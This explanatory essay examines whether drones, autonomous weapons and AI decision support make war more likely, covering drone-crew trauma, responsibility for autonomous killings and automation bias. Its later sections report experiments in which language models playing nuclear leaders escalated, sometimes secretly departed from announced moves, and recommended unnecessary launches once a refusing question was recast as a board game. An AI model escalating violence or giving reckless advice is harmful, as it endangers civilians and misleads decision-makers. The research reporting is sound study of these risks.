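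A believable threat can make an attack unnecessary, but theorists have long doubted that drones could make a threat believable. Sending soldiers shows that a government is willing to accept losses, while sending machines seems to show the opposite. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this doubt by surveying 259 experienced foreign officers at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. She found that costly signals impressed them less than theorists had assumed. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute reports in *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that Zegart concludes long wars depend on a state's ability to keep fighting, which cheap drones provide.

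If Zegart is right, some threatened states will give in before anyone fires. But governments may then make threats over smaller matters, as Sterbenz and Trager feared. Zegart's conclusions concern stealthier, faster drones that were still in development, and they apply mainly when a state with armed drones confronts one without them. The survey measured what officers thought of threats, and their governments might respond differently to a real one.

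The best-known sceptics thought that drones would make the use of force between states neither much more nor much less likely. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), argued that drones would rarely win wars because air defences can destroy them, and that governments would go on using them mainly against terrorists and domestic opponents. Fuhrmann also saw a possible benefit. In *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, he explains that drones watching a contested border could reduce uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Such uncertainty is one of the causes of war in Fearon's theory. The political scientist Michael Boyle disputed the 2016 paper a year later in the journal that had published it.

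Part of the sceptical case is out of date because it dealt with large, expensive drones, and cheap ones are now so numerous that air defences struggle to stop them. Commonweal attributes about three quarters of the casualties in Ukraine to drones, and reports that Iranian drones costing $35,000 or less forced the United States to fire interceptors costing up to $3 million each. But this evidence concerns how states fight and doesn't show that drones led them to start wars. Early in Russia's invasion, tanks and artillery did most of the damage. The forecast about domestic opponents has held up well in Sudan, where drones killed more than a thousand civilians in the first five months of 2026 during fighting between the army and a rival paramilitary force.

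Comparing states that own drones with states that don't can mislead, because governments buy weapons when they expect to need them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, compiled the first systematic data on which countries acquire drones and linked acquisition to security threats. Suppose 50 states face serious threats and 50 don't. In any decade, 20% of the threatened states and 2% of the safe ones use force, whether or not they own drones. If 30 threatened states and five safe ones buy drones, about 17% of the owners will use force, compared with 8% of the others, even though drones have no effect in this example.

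A convincing study would have to follow states before and after they acquired drones, and compare them with similar states under similar threats that did not. Even then, a government might have bought drones because it was already planning an attack. Lin-Greenberg notes an argument that cheap drones make frozen conflicts easier to reopen, because they help a state threaten punishment and break a stalemate. But a government already determined to break a stalemate is also likely to buy drones.

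### From remote control to autonomy

Drone pilots thousands of miles from the battlefield are already so safe that autonomous weapons can't make them much safer. If voters hardly distinguish between drones and crewed aircraft in attacks on militants, replacing the pilot with software gives them little reason to become more warlike. Autonomy could matter more against a strong opponent that can jam the link between a drone and its pilot. Drones that can finish an attack alone would let a state attack at low risk in disputes where it now has to risk crewed aircraft or hold back. Those are the disputes in which the CNAS respondents clearly preferred to send machines. A shortage of trained pilots would also no longer limit the number of attacks.

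The Trump administration's legal argument for the boat strikes would apply unchanged to autonomous weapons. No part of it depends on a person flying the drone, and an autonomous weapon would keep American personnel at least as far from harm.

Restraint after a loss is less certain to carry over to autonomous aircraft. Nobody dies when one crashes, so leaders should feel as little need to avenge it as they do a remotely piloted drone. But the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames had half an hour to argue, and some players used it to talk others out of a strike. If an armed escort returned fire on its own, the first shots would come before any such discussion.

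The drone record is also least informative about wars between equals, because the United States has flown most of its strikes against groups that could barely fight back. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), expects wars between machines to be "easier to start, harder to finish". His argument is historical, and he doesn't test it. He writes that when evenly matched states fight for survival, the fighting escalates until it draws in large numbers of people, however many machines they started with.

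## Does distance from the killing weaken restraint?

The second claim in the August argument is that people are less inclined to hold back when they are far from the harm they cause. This claim conflates three kinds of distance. Physical distance is between the person who operates a weapon and the person it hits. Political distance is between a leader and the people killed, as well as their grieving families. Causal distance arises when software comes between an order and a death, so that nobody seems to have decided on that particular death.

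Physical distance from the killing and distance from its human consequences don't always go together. A soldier who launches an autonomous drone from a trench may be only a few kilometres from the man it kills and never learn that he existed. A president who sends commandos abroad is far from the fighting but will have to face their families if the raid fails.

### What drone crews see

The idea that physical distance makes killing easier owes much to the 1995 book *On Killing*, in which Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued that most people strongly resist killing someone at close range and that this resistance fades as the victim gets further away. In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, extended the idea to screens. She warned that a weapon's interface can become a "moral buffer" that gives operators emotional distance and lets them shift responsibility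 onto the computer.

Large military drones fit this theory badly because their cameras show crews their victims up close. The American radio station WRVO (2011) described crews who watched the same piece of ground in Afghanistan or Iraq for days, sometimes months. They saw people with their families and then might be ordered to shoot. Bomber crews in earlier wars dropped their bombs and flew away, but according to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), drone crews have to keep the camera on the target after the strike and watch people carry away bleeding survivors or wrap the dead in blankets.

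Researchers have mostly studied how killing from a distance affects the crews. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed Americans who operated Predator and Reaper drones, many of whom spent 30 to 50 hours a week watching live images of war. Commanders emailed the crews a link to an anonymous questionnaire, and 1,084 people, or 49%, took part. Each rated 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) over the past month. Forty-seven people, or 4.3%, had enough symptoms of at least moderate severity to meet the criteria for the disorder. The researchers compare this with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment, and also cite a rate of about 3.5% for American adults in any one year.

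Half of the crews didn't reply, and those who did may have played down their symptoms. But the missing replies alone probably don't explain the gap. For the true rate to reach 10%, about 15% of those who didn't reply would have to meet the criteria, more than three times the rate among those who did.

The comparison with returning troops is weak evidence about the effects of killing, though, because soldiers on the ground also fear for their own lives. Pilots of crewed aircraft are a better comparison group, since they too kill from a distance. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013) describes a study in which Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011. The two groups fared about the same on 12 mental health outcomes. The data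 came from medical records, however, and pilots have a reason to avoid doctors, because a diagnosis can ground them.

A later survey deals more directly with conscience. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 drone crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event live on screen. About 6% met the criteria for PTSD. The risk rose with the number of times they had seen enemy forces kill bystanders and the number of times they felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. So at least some people feel responsible for deaths thousands of miles away, although their distress may be a cause of that feeling rather than a result.

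PTSD may also be the wrong thing to count, because its usual definition requires exposure to death or serious danger, and crews who kill remotely often don't qualify. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the harm people suffer when their own actions violate their deeply held values. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which crews who carried out strikes reported more guilt and shame than crews who only watched. The review is inconsistent on whether drone crews suffer PTSD more or less often than combat troops, so its other findings may be less reliable too.

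In the few available figures, distress is higher among more experienced drone crews, whereas it should be lower if crews simply got used to killing. American crew members with more than two years in the job were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as newer ones. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical PTSD among 41 Israeli drone operators, but those who had served for more than three years had average depression scores about twice as high as the others, though still in the normal range. Long hours and shift work could explain much of this. The US Congress has since ordered a broader study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout among drone crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

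All of this research measures suffering rather than restraint. A pilot may fire without hesitation and still suffer for years. A direct test would need records of how often drone crews questioned an order or called off a strike, and the same records for soldiers who could see their target without a camera. The studies are evidence against the idea that a screen makes killing feel like a video game, but they don't show whether drone crews hold back as much as infantry would.

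Autonomy could remove the contact altogether. A Church Times columnist, writing in May 2026 about drone videos from Ukraine, observed that someone had picked out the strangers in them and chosen to kill one man and not his comrade in a different ditch, but added that drones can now be largely autonomous. When software chooses whom to kill, nobody has to watch a family for a week before the attack or look at the bodies afterwards. In Zaporizhzhia, no pilot could see three people running for shelter and steer away.

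One argument for autonomous weapons is that they would spare crews this distress. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from an American defence institute in Hawaii, Filler calls this argument compelling but incomplete, because distress is also a sign that people still take killing seriously. Filler borrows a related worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that moral judgement is a skill that fades without practice. But nobody has shown that distress makes crews more careful, and without that evidence it would be hard to defend keeping them in distress to protect other people.

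### What is known about leaders?

A leader's physical distance from the killing hardly depends on the weapon. A president in Washington is as far from Yemen when an F-16 drops the bomb as when a drone does, and Kant's monarch also stayed at home. Replacing soldiers with machines reduces the deaths that matter most politically. Relatives of dead American soldiers vote and speak to reporters, while relatives of people killed in Yemen have no vote in American elections. But the claim about cost already covers a fall in the country's own deaths. The distance claim adds something only if leaders also come to care less about deaths on the other side.

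There is almost no direct evidence that distance from the killing weakens leaders' restraint. Grossman wrote about soldiers, the trauma researchers studied crews, and Walsh and Schulzke questioned members of the public. Lin-Greenberg's military players were closer to the position of leaders, but their games varied whether Americans had died, not how much the players saw of the enemy's dead. President Trump's reported reason for calling off the 2019 strike on Iran was that it would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. That is a single case, but it suggests that a leader can weigh harm to foreigners from the other side of the world.

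The claim about leaders is therefore mostly inference. It assumes that distance makes soldiers readier to kill, that leaders resemble soldiers in this respect, and that AI puts leaders further from the killing than they were before. The drone studies weaken the first assumption, and the second seems untested. The third is doubtful because drones film their attacks, and anyone with a phone can now watch men die in Ukraine. Commonweal takes the opposite view, that remote weapons make the horrors of war abstract for society as well as for those who fight. Researchers could test whether distance affects leaders' decisions by asking experienced officials to approve or reject the same strike, giving some a casualty estimate and others a video of the people in the building.

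Filler suggests that leaders might also lose restraint through causal distance from the killing. Calculations, confidence scores and approval procedures can act as a "moral car wash", so leaders experience a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they did. Everyone from those who collect the data to those who pass on the recommendation can feel like a technical contributor. Filler offers this as a warning and has no measurements of how leaders feel.

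### The responsibility gap, step by step

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, gave the best-known argument about causal distance in a 2007 paper called *Killer Robots*. He reasoned as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. To kill people without caring who answers for it is to treat them as if their deaths didn't matter.
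2. A fully autonomous weapon would learn from experience and choose targets for reasons of its own, so neither its makers nor its users could fully predict or control its choices.
3. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Holding them responsible for its later choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their grown-up children do.
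4. The commander took a risk by using the weapon. But the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less its choice belongs to the commander.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is left to answer for the deaths, so using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

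The second step limits the argument's reach. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow himself doubts that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen fuel tanks as the kind of target, picked the service station and decided to launch. He points out that older weapons could do something similar. Israel's Harpy flies around until someone switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. A modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tank from a tractor, and Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about that. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the problem as more immediate, because many AI weapons are black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings, while the law still governs human decisions.

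### Can someone always answer?

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that commanders answer for whatever they deploy. Filler places AI in a long line of weapons, including long-range artillery and strategic bombers, that moved the people who use force away from those who suffer it without changing who was responsible. A cruise missile doesn't intend to destroy a building, so the intention must belong to the person who authorised the attack. Filler's model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. He concludes that if an accountability gap appears, institutions have created it by choice or neglect.

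Filler also answers Sparrow's point about unpredictability. The laws of war require commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. A commander answers for the effects of a weapon she can predict and for the decision to use one she can't. This leaves one difficult case, a weapon that passes honest and thorough tests and then kills civilians in a way nobody could have foreseen. The navy can still dismiss the captain, but few people would call her a killer. Filler mainly needs someone to answer for the deaths, whereas Sparrow is looking for someone who deserves blame for them.

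Filler's reply seems strong enough on this point. An ordinary missile with a hidden manufacturing fault can also kill people without anyone deserving the blame, and hardly anyone concludes that all missiles are immoral. If an autonomous weapon makes such errors often, they are no longer unforeseeable, and continuing to use it is reckless. Software does make the problem larger in one respect, because the same hidden fault could be in thousands of weapons before anyone notices it.

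The reply doesn't refute the claim about restraint, however. Commanders can remain morally and legally responsible without feeling responsible, and Filler's own warning is that they may stop feeling it.

Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that a state is also responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whether or not they use AI, under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Every state has a legal interest in the basic rules that protect civilians, so countries other than the victim's may respond to violations, for example by suspending weapons exports.

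State responsibility is harder to prove when a militia uses the weapon. Under the stricter of two legal tests, from the International Court of Justice, a state that backs the militia is responsible only if it directed or enforced the violation, and opaque software can hide who directed what. Enforcement is weak in any case, because alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to act. State responsibility is also a separate question from Sparrow's, since a state can owe compensation to a bereaved family even if no individual deserves punishment.

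Armed forces can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Filler would make developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorising the weapon's use, and states for the rules and institutions around it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) similarly proposes design limits and oversight throughout a system's life. Assigning responsibility in advance works best when the duties are specific. A developer's promise to report every known navigation fault, for example, is easier to check than a promise to deliver a "safe" system, whose meaning the developer can dispute for years.

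### Who is to blame for Zaporizhzhia?

Of the August article's candidates for blame (soldier, commander, programmer, company and government), the commander is the strongest for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Someone approved targeting fuel canisters in a city with drones that no operator could control. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. People made that choice before the launch, so the accusation doesn't depend on any theory about what the machine decided.

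How much the soldier who launched the drone is to blame depends on whether he knew what the software would look for. The drone strayed because it miscalculated its path. The programmers share the blame if they knew this happened often and kept quiet, but if they reported it, more of the blame belongs to whoever accepted the risk.

A company that supplied software for this attack would be in much the same position as the programmers, but a company that made a general-purpose part would not. According to Sparrow, the drone carried a widely available Nvidia chip, and selling such a chip does not amount to choosing a target. The Russian government is legally responsible for its army's conduct, whatever investigators might find about the others.

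So the case has several plausible culprits. It lacks an independent investigator with access to the Russian records.

### Would a traceable chain help?

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the August article calls for a chain of responsibility that investigators can follow from a system's design and training to the person who approves lethal force. It would help where people disagree about facts. Suppose developers train a system to recognise hostile behaviour in cities, and a commander uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is part of ordinary farm life. The software works as designed, and civilians die. A good record would show whether the developers stated the limit and whether the commander had read it. Filler thinks AI systems could leave better evidence than human decisions do, since people under stress forget what they knew and which options they rejected.

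But he also insists that being able to trace a decision doesn't make anyone accountable for it. A log can record who approved an attack, but someone with the power to act on it still has to read it. The Russian army may have complete records of the July strike, but they won't help the families if the army never releases them.

A record of approval can also be misleading. Responsible Statecraft, citing +972 Magazine, describes people approving AI-generated targets in only a few seconds, as reporters found with Israel's Lavender system. In such a case, the record would name an officer who had decided very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that such formal human judgement could become a "legal alibi for algorithmic killing". Filler expects senior leaders to benefit, because they can plead ignorance while the blame falls on people below them.

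More detailed records could partly correct this. If a log shows that an officer approved hundreds of targets at a few seconds each, investigators can ask who set that pace and who decided that so brief a review was enough. To answer them, the records would have to include orders about speed, test results and purchasing decisions as well as the final approval. They would discourage carelessness only if senior people expected to lose their jobs or go to prison over what the records contained.

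Even this chain would not cover the decision whether to use force at all. Elke Schwarz, in Ethics & International Affairs, argues that people should ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons comply with the law. To help answer that question, the records would have to cover the cabinet's decision to attack, including what ministers knew about the expected deaths and which peaceful options they had turned down.

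## Can AI advice push leaders towards war?

A cabinet deciding whether to attack another country relies on estimates of the enemy's intentions, the likely length of the war and the consequences of waiting. AI software can now help produce these estimates. If they understate the losses a war would bring or overstate its urgency, AI could make leaders more willing to use force even if it replaces no soldiers.

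### Two routes into the decision

Most research on military AI concerns the battlefield, but Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have brought specialists together to study the decision to go to war. Their 2026 paper, *Computer says, "war"*, describes two ways AI could enter that decision.

One route to war is automated self-defence. A government authorises a machine in advance to respond to certain attacks without further human approval, for example by striking back at the source of a cyberattack. If the response amounts to an act of war, the country is at war before any minister has considered the case. The other is decision support, which leaves the choice to leaders.

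In Erskine's policy report from the same project, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks lists ways automated systems could start a war by mistake. Developers may have trained a system badly, another state may have corrupted its data, or two countries' systems may react to each other in ways neither government intended. Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That could make it hard for a government to negotiate an end to a war its software started.

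Erskine and Miller group the dangers into four "complications". When governments interpret a rival's moves, they assume that people with human fears chose them, and that assumption fails if a machine shaped the choice. Leaders may also defer to software and lose the skill of judging for themselves. Neil Renic, another member of the project, fears that leaders will lose a "tragic sensibility" that helps them ask the right questions before a war.

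The other two complications concern institutions. Many AI systems can't show how they reached a result, so a government might be unable to explain to citizens why it went to war. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British inquiry could examine the government's reasons. If a machine-learning system had produced the central estimate, the inquiry might have found a number but no reasoning to examine. The last complication is that AI changes the organisations that adopt it. Erskine and Jenny Davis expect states that rely on it heavily to learn less from experience and respond less to criticism from abroad.

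### What governments are doing now

There is much better evidence of AI being used for intelligence and planning than for decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the national security consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have tested systems that predict enemy attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements with defence companies to supply their models for national security work. Scale AI's "Defense Llama" adapts a Meta model for planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. The reported uses of AI in the 2026 war on Iran also concerned how to fight rather than whether to go to war.

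Armed forces and their advisers also use AI in wargames. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game about an Arctic conflict in which AI played Russia against a NATO team. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that the major powers already use AI in wargames but that its role in their real military decisions remains uncertain.

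Governments have been clearest about human control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control any decision to use them. These promises don't cover the AI advice those people might read before deciding. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, so a president in a crisis might receive several conflicting AI assessments.

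Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that it remains speculative. They cite the spread of AI in other fields, governments' fear of falling behind and technology companies' interest in selling it. These are good reasons to expect more AI in the reports that reach a president, but weaker reasons to expect presidents to let software decide whether to fight, since leaders also have political aims and their own advisers.

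### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, could give software great influence even when a person makes the formal decision. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles killed three people after the automated tracking and identification systems failed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the deaths partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

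Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would recognise when to check. They tested this on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft whose features were obscured.

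In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right.

When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This pattern fits the theory, but the estimate for people with the most background is based on few participants. Only 25 of some 9,000 answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

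Changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. They also deferred to people, and a well-tested human analyst changed more minds than a well-tested algorithm did. The algorithm changed more minds only when both were still in training.

Still, a rate of 25% means more deference than it seems to. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted people's first answers about half the time. If participants never changed an answer that the algorithm had confirmed, those with a moderate background deferred to the algorithm in about half of the cases where it disagreed with them.

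Identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding on war. The task has a right answer, and Horowitz and Kahn chose it because fairly junior personnel do such work. But a junior operator's error can reach senior leaders. A president who hears that an enemy bomber has crossed the border may never learn that the operator first identified the aircraft correctly, then changed the answer because of an algorithm's advice.

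### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Other experiments test what AI would choose without a human involved. Most use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An early landmark was a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues with five models. According to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback about its answers.

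In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much richer game with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of one of two invented nuclear powers. Every model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 told the players the deadline.

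On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell.

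In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached level 450, where the use of battlefield nuclear weapons begins. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may overstate actual use, because Payne counts every level from 450 up, including level 850, which is only a threat to attack the enemy's homeland. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in the alliance crisis, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing.

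All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, and the accident rule escalated each choice to all-out war.

The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those at level 450 or above.

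Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached level 450 in all eight. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the scenarios may have caused part of the change.

### Why the same model can look reckless or restrained

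In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice and got very different results. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. In those, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers used real countries as the decision-makers and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of those answers depending on the model.

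Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also tested nine models as advisers, but most readily recommended a nuclear launch. The models advised Alpha, an invented nuclear power, in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and win the game, and the opponent could not retaliate. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the instructions didn't mention civilians. Even when Alpha was certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2 recommended one in all 30 English-language runs.

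Because GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | What the set-up rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Gaining territory over up to 40 turns | Reached level 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | Being ahead when time ran out | Reached level 450 or above in every game |
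| Touchent | Adviser | Victory, at no cost to Alpha | Recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Nothing, since there was no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation |

A model that advises a leader is not necessarily more careful than one that plays a leader. GPT-5.2 was an adviser in both the most restrained experiment and the most reckless one. The obvious difference is that Touchent's instructions made victory the aim and gave the model no reason to hold back. In a real crisis, officials would write the instructions. An official who asked only how to win could get an aggressive answer from a model that would have advised caution if the official had also mentioned deaths.

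Changes that seem trivial can matter as much, and few officials would suspect that they could affect advice about killing millions of people. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the unnecessary launch in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

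Models' answers also vary when only the order of the options changes. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation, and for 24% of them the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. This variation would help an official who already wants a threatening answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once, and can show the president only that answer.

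All these stakes are fictional, which may affect how the models behave. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Payne's scenarios told some players that their opportunity might not come again, and gave one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictability, so a model that acted boldly was partly following its script. A writer for War on the Rocks concludes that such games reveal little about nuclear conflicts that people control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing this, and wants to know how far models reason as people do before anyone relies on them for analysis.

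Nuclear war is also an odd test of the August argument, which is mainly about wars that seem likely to bring few losses. Advice to use conventional force is more relevant. Of the models in Jensen and colleagues' study, Meta's Llama recommended conventional force most often, in 26% of its answers about escalation. We don't know whether that is too often, because the scenarios had no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison.

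Two older experiments did compare AI with people, but their results conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, put 107 national security experts and several language models into the same crisis near Taiwan, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), another Taiwan game, the human team threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while the AI gave more defensive advice aimed at minimising confrontation. The models in both games are now out of date.

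None of these experiments measured whether leaders act on the advice. An aggressive recommendation does no harm if the president ignores it, but a cautious one can do damage if it fails to warn of a real attack. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, which would come closer to measuring the decision itself.

### Could better information prevent wars?

Some wars begin because a government misjudges its enemy, so better analysis could prevent them. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make this case in Erskine's policy report. They think AI could search past and current data for signs that a rival is acting out of fear, and could help leaders see how their own moves contributed to that fear. They illustrate this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a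 real attack. They still want people to make the decisions, because trust between leaders often grows from meeting face to face.

Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller describe, adds that software doesn't get tired or afraid, and could help commanders picture how each option might play out. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that AI can simulate many scenarios and reveal fragile situations before a real crisis occurs. Payne's results on deadlines are an example. If a time limit makes a losing player desperate, diplomats might hesitate to issue an ultimatum.

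Fearon's theory supports this hope, but only if forecasts become more accurate as the costs of war fall, because less overconfidence is then enough to cause a war.

AI would help prevent war if it brought the two sides' estimates of who would win closer together, but it might instead push them further apart. Each government would give its system secret data about its own new weapons, and each might become more confident of winning. Neither could correct the other without revealing its secrets.

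Leaders can also misread a system's warnings of attack. Suppose that a rival moves troops towards the border 1,000 times, and that ten of these moves are preparations for an attack. A system detects nine of the ten but also raises an alarm in 5% of the harmless cases, or about 50 times. An alarm should therefore raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to about 15%, which justifies putting forces on alert and telephoning the rival. But a leader who hears that the system detects 90% of attacks, and strikes first at every alarm, will be wrong more than four times out of five.

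Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's report, would therefore limit what governments do with AI warnings. For instance, he would use AI to work out how forces should evade an attack, or to verify arms control agreements. He also thinks pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to fire early.

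Officials who have two days to respond to an alarm can question it, send a reconnaissance flight or ask a second team to argue the opposite, but those with ten minutes can do little more than accept or reject it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* warns that decision-makers' biases already tend to favour aggression, and that less time and fading skills would probably make this worse.

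A second opinion also has to be independent. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) lists groupthink among the things that AI would affect. If every ministry buys the same language model, five reports that agree may be no stronger evidence than one.

The overall effect is still uncertain. *Promise or peril?* (McCauley, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment and the British Academy, warns that AI in decision support could fundamentally change calculations about violence, with serious consequences for escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI is somewhat likely to raise the chance of smaller wars drawing in great powers, but leaves open whether better warning and crisis management could offset the danger.

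Even perfect information would prevent only the wars that come from mistakes. A strong state that wants something from a weak one may learn from an accurate forecast that it would win a war quickly and lose almost nobody. If its leaders had been holding back because they feared a long war, the forecast would remove that fear.

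## Can fighting at machine speed escalate beyond human control?

Leaders usually have some time to question bad advice from software, but the third claim in the August article concerns fighting that leaves them none. If two armies let machines respond to each other's attacks, a border incident could become a battle before anyone in authority hears of it. The literature reviewed in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes such "flash wars" among the risks. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre asked how anyone would control escalation in a war fought at superhuman speed, and said there are no good answers yet.

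The Economist raised the same worry in December 2026. According to RBC's Russian summary, *Экономист предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist warned of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop"), robotic systems can make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies that use AI could escalate beyond anyone's control. A shorter summary, Daryo's *The Economist Warns of Uncontrollable Wars Fueled by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the magazine compares AI's potential military impact to that of nuclear technology and says the rules lag behind an arms race.

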